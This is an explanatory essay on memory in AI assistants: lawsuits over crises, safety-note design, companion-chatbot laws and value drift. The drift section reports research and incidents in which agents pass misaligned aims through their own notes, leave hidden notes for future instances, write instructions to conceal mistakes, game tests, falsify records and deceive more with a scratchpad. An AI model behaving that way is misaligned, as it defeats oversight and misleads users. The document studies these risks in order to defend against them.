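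The chat logs cited in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders can't check how much memory contributed. The complaint also alleges that he was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. Even if every allegation is true, it would be hard to separate the effect of memory from that of heavy use.

Later lawsuits make similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's systems stored a man's statements during a manic episode and built a psychiatric profile of him so that GPT-4o could adapt. He survived a suicide attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company stored and profiled a user's suicidal disclosures for months without alerting a crisis provider.

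Other cases concern delusions. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT supported his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed his estate's lawsuit to proceed alongside a state case brought for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The state case is now grouped with a dozen others.

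In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a plaintiff warns that a user's delusions will worsen again when he regains access to ChatGPT. A provider that restores an account after a case like this should decide deliberately whether to restore the old memories too.

Lawyers filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Two of the plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The third suit comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died that April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegation that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them.

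Since the Raine family sued, OpenAI has added parental controls to ChatGPT, started routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. In 2026 it gave ChatGPT a limited way to remember danger from one chat to the next.

### Remembering a crisis without labelling the user

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she has thought about suicide, and in April asks for help with a goodbye letter to her colleagues. She may just be changing jobs. An assistant that doesn't remember the March conversation will write a cheerful letter, but one that does can first ask, kindly and directly, whether she is safe.

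Two years later, the same memory could do more harm than good. If she asks for a sad film and gets a crisis number, she will feel that the assistant is still treating her as a patient. She may then hide her feelings from it, including during a real emergency.

Mistaken labels make permanent records even harder to justify. Imagine software that catches 90% of users in crisis and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, about 150 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. The software would correctly flag 135 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so roughly 88% of its flags would be wrong. Asking the wrongly flagged users a gentle question does little harm, but a lasting psychiatric label could affect their conversations for years.

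A designer has several options:

| What happens to the record | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forgets it when the chat ends | No lasting label | It misses warning signs spread over several chats |
| It goes into ordinary memory | The user needn't repeat her history | It can affect unrelated answers and leak into letters or emails |
| It goes into a separate, short-lived safety note | The assistant can use it when there is serious danger | The user may not know about it or be able to correct it |
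| The user decides what to save | She controls how the assistant describes her | People in acute distress may not think to save anything |

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time, separately from its ordinary personalization, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

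In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, its updates raised the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, which suggests that ChatGPT didn't become noticeably more cautious in everyday chats.

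By default, Claude doesn't save health topics, which should keep most past crises out of its ordinary memory, while Gemini's profile may include them. These settings control personalization, so they don't show how well either assistant recognizes danger that develops over several chats.

OpenAI's separation of safety from personalization seems the best starting point, but its announcement gives no exact time limit and mentions no way for users to read or correct a note. In a better version, notes would expire after perhaps 30 days unless the user showed new signs of danger. Each note would record what the user said, such as "Said on 4 March that she didn't feel safe alone", rather than a diagnosis such as "suicidal". The assistant could use the notes to ask a question or offer help, but never to choose advertisements, write to the user's employer or keep the user talking.

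The user should also be able to save a plan, such as "If I say I can't sleep, suggest that I call my sister." The assistant can keep it for as long as she wants because she wrote it and can change it. This plan also directs her to another person, which is a healthier use of memory than making the assistant seem irreplaceable. The assistant can use what it remembers without claiming to understand her better than her family does.

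### Current laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users they are talking to an AI, responding to crises, protecting minors and not presenting a chatbot as a licensed professional.

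These laws can reach beyond products sold as companions. California's definition covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. Adding memory to a general assistant could therefore bring it closer to the legal definition of a companion chatbot.

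California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires crisis procedures and lets people sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It also requires chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", was signed in September 2026 and replaces the rules for minors with stricter ones. Its text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

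New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. In October 2026 it added a broader law for minors, which can cover assistants not marketed as companions (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | Required if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Children also get periodic reminders during long sessions | At the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and every three hours in a continuing one |
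| Crisis procedure | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. For a child in credible and imminent danger, notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline | Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |
| Memory for minors | Off by default from July 2027. Only a parent can change this, and information needed for the child's safety is exempt | From January 2027, no use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
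| Other limits for minors | By default, no push notifications, one hour per session and two hours a day | No flattery, claimed relationships, or unprompted questions about emotions beyond a direct response |

California's rules differ somewhat for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to stored chats if the company doesn't use those chats to build a lasting profile. To give these teenagers fuller memory, a company must have effective guardrails, such as controls that keep memory from reinforcing earlier conversations about dangerous topics. Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, but California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old rules for minors may lapse six months before their replacements start.

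California and New York differ on whether a chatbot can use what it remembers about a user's crisis. If a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, California's new law allows a chatbot to use that information on Wednesday to protect her. The ban in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) has no such exception. A New York chatbot can respond to what she says on Wednesday, but apparently can't use what she said on Monday to interpret it. This protects her from being profiled, but it also means the chatbot will miss some warning signs.

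New York's ban also covers physical health. If a 16-year-old told her assistant about a peanut allergy last week, it can't use that information when she asks for a noodle recipe today. The assistant should therefore ask about allergies whenever a minor in New York requests a recipe.

California's law also requires companies to preserve some conversations for at least three years. The duty covers conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it, and applies if the company has notified a parent about an imminent threat or knows that the child died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations. The assistant doesn't have to remember them, because the company can keep them in an archive that the assistant can't read, as with chats preserved for a court case.

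China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. They called for reminders that the user is talking to an AI and a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user clearly said they intended to attempt suicide, and minors would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion. Developers should check the current text, since draft rules can change.

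Reminders are the easiest of these duties to carry out, but by themselves they probably do little to reduce attachment. A user can know that Replika is software and still grieve when it changes. Limits on time, unprompted messages and claims of a special bond address attachment more directly.

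## Keeping the assistant's values stable as memories accumulate

An email assistant's values can drift as it accumulates memories, even if nobody changes its model. Suppose it notes in spring that a freelance designer's clients reply faster to short emails, and in summer that they reply faster still when an email leaves out bad news. In November she asks it to update a client on a late logo, and its draft doesn't mention the delay. Both notes were accurate, and no outsider planted them, but the assistant now in effect aims for quick replies instead of keeping her clients informed.

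### How learning can change an assistant's aims

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this kind of change is likely once assistants learn on the job. The argument has four steps:

1. Assistants that learn after release are more useful, so companies will build them. Herd compares a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions in an office but never gets better at the work.
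2. What they learn will include beliefs about themselves and their goals. A memory that can hold the right folder for a report can also hold "LLM agents are a type of person".
3. A new belief can change how an assistant applies its values. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people would act very differently if it concluded that "people" includes some animals or AIs.
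4. The assistant's behaviour can therefore move away from the behaviour its developers tested.

Companies have since confirmed the first step by releasing such assistants. The other steps show that drift can happen, but not how fast or in which direction. Herd accepts that most new beliefs only help an assistant pursue the goals it already has, and that reflection might make its values more consistent, for better or worse. In practice, useful and harmful lessons are hard to tell apart. "Clients reply faster to short emails" is worth knowing, but it also led towards hiding the delay.

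*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2025) argues that some values are likely to spread more than others. Most passing tendencies give a model no reason to save anything to memory, but a wish to influence later sessions gives it one. Values of this kind are therefore the most likely to enter memory even if they are rare, and many of them are dangerous. Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AIs and leaves a note to make later copies care more, which over many sessions could turn the objection into a lasting aim.

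The argument applies most strongly to a memory that many copies of a model share. Suppose 1,000 users each hold three sessions a day, and the model writes such a note in one session in 1,000. About three notes appear every day whether or not the users share a store, but a note in a shared store can affect everyone's sessions instead of just one person's.

### Readable notes and opaque changes

The danger also depends on the form the learning takes. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani and Arike, examines systems that keep learning after release. The fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, recommends that people be able to read what such a system has learned and undo it. It also distinguishes bounded changes, which keep a system fairly close to the version its developers tested, from unbounded ones.

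At the safer extreme, an assistant has a limited file of plain-text notes and weights that never change. Anyone can read the file, and deleting it restores the version the developers tested. At the other extreme, the weights keep changing as the assistant works, so nobody can read what it has learned, and it may end up very different from the tested version. The memories of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are much closer to the first extreme, which makes drift in these products easier to find and reverse.

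Plain text doesn't guarantee that people can follow what is happening, though. The post lists four features that affect how well they can:

- whether the memories are in ordinary language
- whether people can tell how the system finds them
- whether people can detach them from the model
- whether the model mentions a memory in its written reasoning when it uses it

The designer's assistant might do well on the first and third and badly on the others. The designer could read the note about bad news in her settings without realizing that it had shaped today's draft.

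Some researchers doubt that text alone can support open-ended learning, such as mastering a new field of science. A personal assistant doesn't need that kind of learning to remember a user's clients, deadlines and peanut allergy, so its developers have little reason to accept changes they can't inspect.

### Why tests before release go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. If it then learns from its users' work, it gradually becomes a different system from the one that passed its safety evaluations.

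The example mainly concerns changes to weights, but a memory store creates the same problem. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe a system's reply, y, as a draw from

p(y | z, x)

where x is the request and z is everything the system carries over from earlier sessions. A frozen model always has the same z, so developers can learn a lot by trying many requests. In an assistant with memory, z differs between users and changes after almost every session. Even 30 yes-or-no facts about a user allow 2³⁰, or more than a billion, different stores. Most of the differences won't matter, but developers can't be sure in advance which ones will.

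Developers can fill a test store with invented memories, but Mallen points out that this leaves out how a real store develops. In a real store, what the assistant saves in March affects how it acts in April, which affects what it saves in May. An invented store of the same size lacks this history.

Ideally, developers would retest a system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when each user's copy changes so often. They propose putting a system through long simulated histories before release, and training separate software to forecast how its behaviour will develop. They acknowledge that this may be hard, because small early differences can lead to very different behaviour later. If a system stays safe with twenty simulated users for a year, that is encouraging evidence, but it can't rule out a bad outcome with another user.

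Memory could also help an agent recognize a test. DeChant warns that an agent might learn when safety checks usually happen or what they usually contain, and behave well only during them. Testers should therefore run tests on a copy of the memory store and discard whatever the assistant writes to that copy.

### What experiments have found

In 2025, Mallen called the spread of bad values through memory speculative, because there were no clear examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have since produced several kinds of drift, though researchers usually created the conditions for it on purpose.

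Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that a coding agent refused fewer harmful requests after ordinary work. They had it solve standard programming problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with its own strategies in the context window. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Perhaps notes about how to finish tasks encourage a model to finish whatever comes next. This result comes from one agent running on one open model, so others may be more stable.

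Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented histories of which actions had pleased customers. In one example, a service agent that had received good feedback after giving refunds began offering them to people who hadn't asked. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models chose actions that had worked before but went against the interests of users or the business. The histories were designed to make those actions tempting, so the result shows a weakness but not how often it would appear in everyday use.

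Stored preferences can also affect unrelated actions. A designer who buys the cheapest option for herself may not want the cheapest insurance on a client's shipment. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 105 such scenarios in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Models chose worse settings for an action 38% to 83% of the time when their memory contained irrelevant personality traits, compared with 5% to 12% when it contained neutral memories. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to provoke the problem.

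### Aims passed from one session to the next

The most direct test of Mallen's concern is *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether a model with a bad aim could pass it on through its own notes. In the first session, special instructions gave the model an aim that its user wouldn't endorse, but the model couldn't act on it. In the second, a model with normal instructions read the notes and could act on the aim. In one of the 20 scenarios, the aim was to soften emails that the user had dictated word for word.

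When the instructions stated the aim openly, the second model carried it out in 58% of runs. The rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions described only what the first model cared about, the rate was 18%. With neutral instructions in the first session, it was zero.

Some aims persisted through 100 unrelated sessions. Kimi K3 still softened the dictated emails in nearly every run, although other notes had accumulated alongside the original. In a more harmful scenario, the assistant in a later session recognized the inherited note as suspicious and saved a warning, after which the aim stopped spreading.

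Das and colleagues searched for instructions that would produce this behaviour and built an opportunity for it into every second session. Their results show that notes can carry an aim from one session to another, but not how often an ordinary assistant would develop such an aim. For product designers, the most relevant result is that a model with normal instructions often acted on a bad note just because the note was in its memory.

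Other examples were unplanned. Das and colleagues cite an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for its future instances, and OpenAI models that wrote unauthorized instructions into summaries of their own work, including instructions to conceal mistakes. In July 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI used an internal software registry to leave notes, which later agents read and built on. These cases involve agents' working notes rather than a chatbot's profile of its user, but they make the threat Mallen describes less speculative than it was in 2025.

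Users can carry a persona between chats that share no memory. Adele Lopez has described "spiral personas", which persuade people to bring them back in new chats, share prompts that recreate them and post descriptions of them online. Herd mentions similar reports of a ChatGPT persona called Nova that said it was self-aware and wanted to survive. Some people suspected that ChatGPT's memory made this possible, but Herd hadn't investigated the reports. Clearing the memory store wouldn't stop users from pasting a persona back in, which matters especially if they have grown attached to it.

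### Does drift keep growing?

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models drifted from their users' original instructions during long conversations, and found that the drift tended to level off rather than keep growing. Reminding the models of the instructions reduced it.

A simple equation shows why this can happen:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)dₜ + b

Each session adds an amount b to the drift d, and corrections remove a share k of the existing drift, so d levels off at b / k. If each session adds 2 points and corrections remove 10%, drift levels off at 20 points. If reminders raise the correction to 20%, it levels off at 10 points. If nothing corrects the drift, it keeps growing.

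*Drift No More?* studied single conversations, so its result may not hold for memory that lasts for months. k rises when a user corrects her assistant or its software returns to her original messages, but it could be close to zero when the assistant keeps rewriting its own summary.

Warnings may also help. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread among groups of AI agents through messages and through files that remained after the agents' context windows were cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them. An assistant's instructions could similarly tell it to treat its notes as claims to check against the current request, not as orders. But the agents in the study were openly trying to persuade one another, and an assistant may find a note in its own memory more trustworthy.

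### DeChant's four principles

DeChant proposes four rules for memory in AI agents. The last column of the table compares them with the main chatbots in late 2026.

| Rule | Reason | Do current assistants follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users can understand the memories | People can check what an agent did and ask what was different this time | Mostly, though ChatGPT's summary can leave out details |
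| Users can add and delete memories | They can protect their privacy, and influence what the agent draws on when it plans | Mostly, though copies may remain in chats or connected apps |
| People can separate the memories from the rest of the system | Deletion is unreliable if a memory is spread throughout a model | Yes, where the memories are text outside the model |
| The AI can't edit the memories | The record stays accurate | No |

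Under the second rule, a user could delete mistakes and also add examples of things the assistant should never do, so that it recognizes when it is starting to do something similar. The designer might save the email that hid the logo's delay, along with the version she would have sent.

DeChant includes the fourth rule because an agent could otherwise improve its record instead of its work. Suppose a company rewards an agent for the number of customers it reports having helped. The agent could score better by changing its memory of a failed case than by helping the next customer. DeChant accepts that software has to shape a memory when creating it, but wants the AI not to alter it afterward.

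Current assistants break this rule. ChatGPT rewrites its profile of the user, Claude writes its own topics, and OpenClaw can edit its own checklist. Following the rule strictly would make these products much less convenient, since few people want to write every memory themselves.

User review partly makes up for this. A user can easily spot a false memory that she is vegetarian or an outdated one that she lives in Leeds. She is the best judge of whether she asked for softer emails. But she has much more trouble judging a lesson such as "Clients respond better to positive updates", which sounds sensible but can lead the assistant to leave a delay out of an update. She is also unlikely to notice when a summary changes by a few words each week.

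Das and colleagues found that even careful review misses a lot. They had Claude Opus 4.8 read every note before the software saved it and reject suspicious ones. Across 156 combinations of model and scenario, this reduced the rate at which aims passed between sessions from 71% to 34%. The review worked much better against plainly harmful aims than against subtler ones, which often looked like ordinary policies or lessons. The reviewing model saw only the text of the note, so a user who knows what she asked for might catch some notes it missed, though most users won't read every note.

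A better arrangement is for the software to keep the user's own messages and a log of the assistant's actions in a record that the model can't edit, while the model writes its working notes separately. This preserves most of the accuracy that DeChant wants. A note that changes how the assistant behaves should take effect only after the user approves it, as with standing instructions.

### Why written memories can make an assistant safer

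The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent is safer if it keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary language, because it is easier to direct and inspect than one whose goals are encoded in its weights. People can state a goal in a sentence, read the agent's plan and stop the agent before it acts. A weaker AI could also check the plans automatically.

They also consider what would happen if the underlying model developed its own goals. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing the plan in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". They add that the model would have little idea how to steer the agent, because nobody would have told it that its answers controlled one.

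The second reply is less convincing now, because current models often receive instructions that describe their tools and memory, and the models in Das and colleagues' experiments used both. The first reply is still partly right, because the notes in those experiments were readable and a reviewer caught about half of the problem. But readable notes help only if someone reads them, and even then a harmful plan can look harmless.

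Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate that agents of this kind could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 10% to 1.9%, or even 0.05%. They calculated these figures by assuming how much each step of the risk would shrink, so the figures illustrate what the argument would imply if it were right but aren't evidence for it.

Memory also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. When the designer finds that a client never heard about the delay, she can use the assistant's notes to trace the mistake to the lesson that caused it. A model with no memory might make the same kind of mistake and leave no record to examine. But DeChant warns that memory can also help an agent keep up a complicated lie, because it remembers what it has already told people. In one simulation, GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad, a crude form of memory.

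A more radical proposal, still a working draft, would take control of memory away from the user. It is meant for a future in which AIs may have interests of their own and can decline work. Each AI would keep a private memory of its relationship with a user and consult it before agreeing to work with them again. The user could find out what the AI remembered but couldn't erase the memory or turn it off. To keep its values from drifting, the AI could return to an earlier version of itself, and earlier versions could check later ones.

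This reverses DeChant's second rule, and it would be a poor fit for today's assistants. An assistant could keep a wrong or painful memory about a user indefinitely, and European users have a legal right to erasure in many situations. The case for it depends on whether AIs have interests that deserve protection, a much larger question than chatbot design. The draft's procedure for sharing lessons beyond one user's private memory would still be useful. The user sees the original beside an anonymous version, and the lesson isn't shared if she doesn't respond.

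### Limiting drift in practice

Separate memory stores limit how far a bad lesson can spread. Mallen suggests several independent memories instead of one shared store, and DeChant favours keeping some agents' memories apart for the same reason. A company can still share a general lesson, such as a better way to read invoices, after a person has reviewed it.

Periodic resets remove lessons that nobody has confirmed. Every three months, for example, the software could delete the assistant's working notes and rebuild them from the user's own messages, keeping the facts and rules she has approved. This would lose some useful habits, so the user should be able to keep any that she recognizes. A reset also has to cover every place where the assistant can save text. When Das and colleagues took away the memory tools, models wrote the aim to an ordinary file in 74% of first sessions, and the aim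 still affected the second session in 11% of runs.

Old memories can still affect an assistant's behavior after a company changes the model. In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out an aim in one of eight runs when it inherited its own notes, but in five of eight when it inherited notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini. A company should test a new model with old memories before switching users to it.

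The designer can compare the assistant with a fresh copy that lacks the accumulated notes. If she asks both versions to update the client about the logo and only the fresh copy mentions the delay, the notes are the likely cause. Some differences will be improvements, because the notes also contain useful context. Giving the fresh copy the user's confirmed facts and prohibitions makes the comparison fairer. Comparing the two on every request would be expensive, but the software could do it for a small sample of requests and for any draft that leaves out something the user asked for.

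*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three problems that testers should look for. In semantic drift, facts become less accurate as software repeatedly summarizes them. In procedural drift, a poor way of working becomes a habit. In goal drift, behaviour moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory. The paper measures semantic drift by converting the current memory and a reliable record into embeddings and calculating the distance between them. This takes little compute, but "Always ask before sending" and "Never ask before sending" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. Detecting that difference reliably would require testing the assistant's behaviour.

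For this, a team could adapt the paired test of memory, which runs the same requests with different memories, and repeat it every few months. The requests should check whether the assistant asks before sending, reports its own mistakes, keeps to dictated wording and refuses improper requests. The team compares three versions of the memory, using volunteers' stores or those of simulated users. Suppose it gets these invented failure rates:

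| Memory used | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| Rebuilt from the user's own messages | 5% | 6% |
| The assistant's current notes | 5% | 15% |

The first row suggests that the model hasn't changed, and the second that the user's statements aren't responsible, so the problem is probably in the notes the assistant wrote. If a single note is causing the failures, the team can find it by removing half of the notes, testing again and continuing with whichever half causes the failures. With 64 notes, this takes six rounds. If several notes cause the problem only in combination, as in the case of the late logo, the search is harder, and rebuilding the whole set may be quicker.
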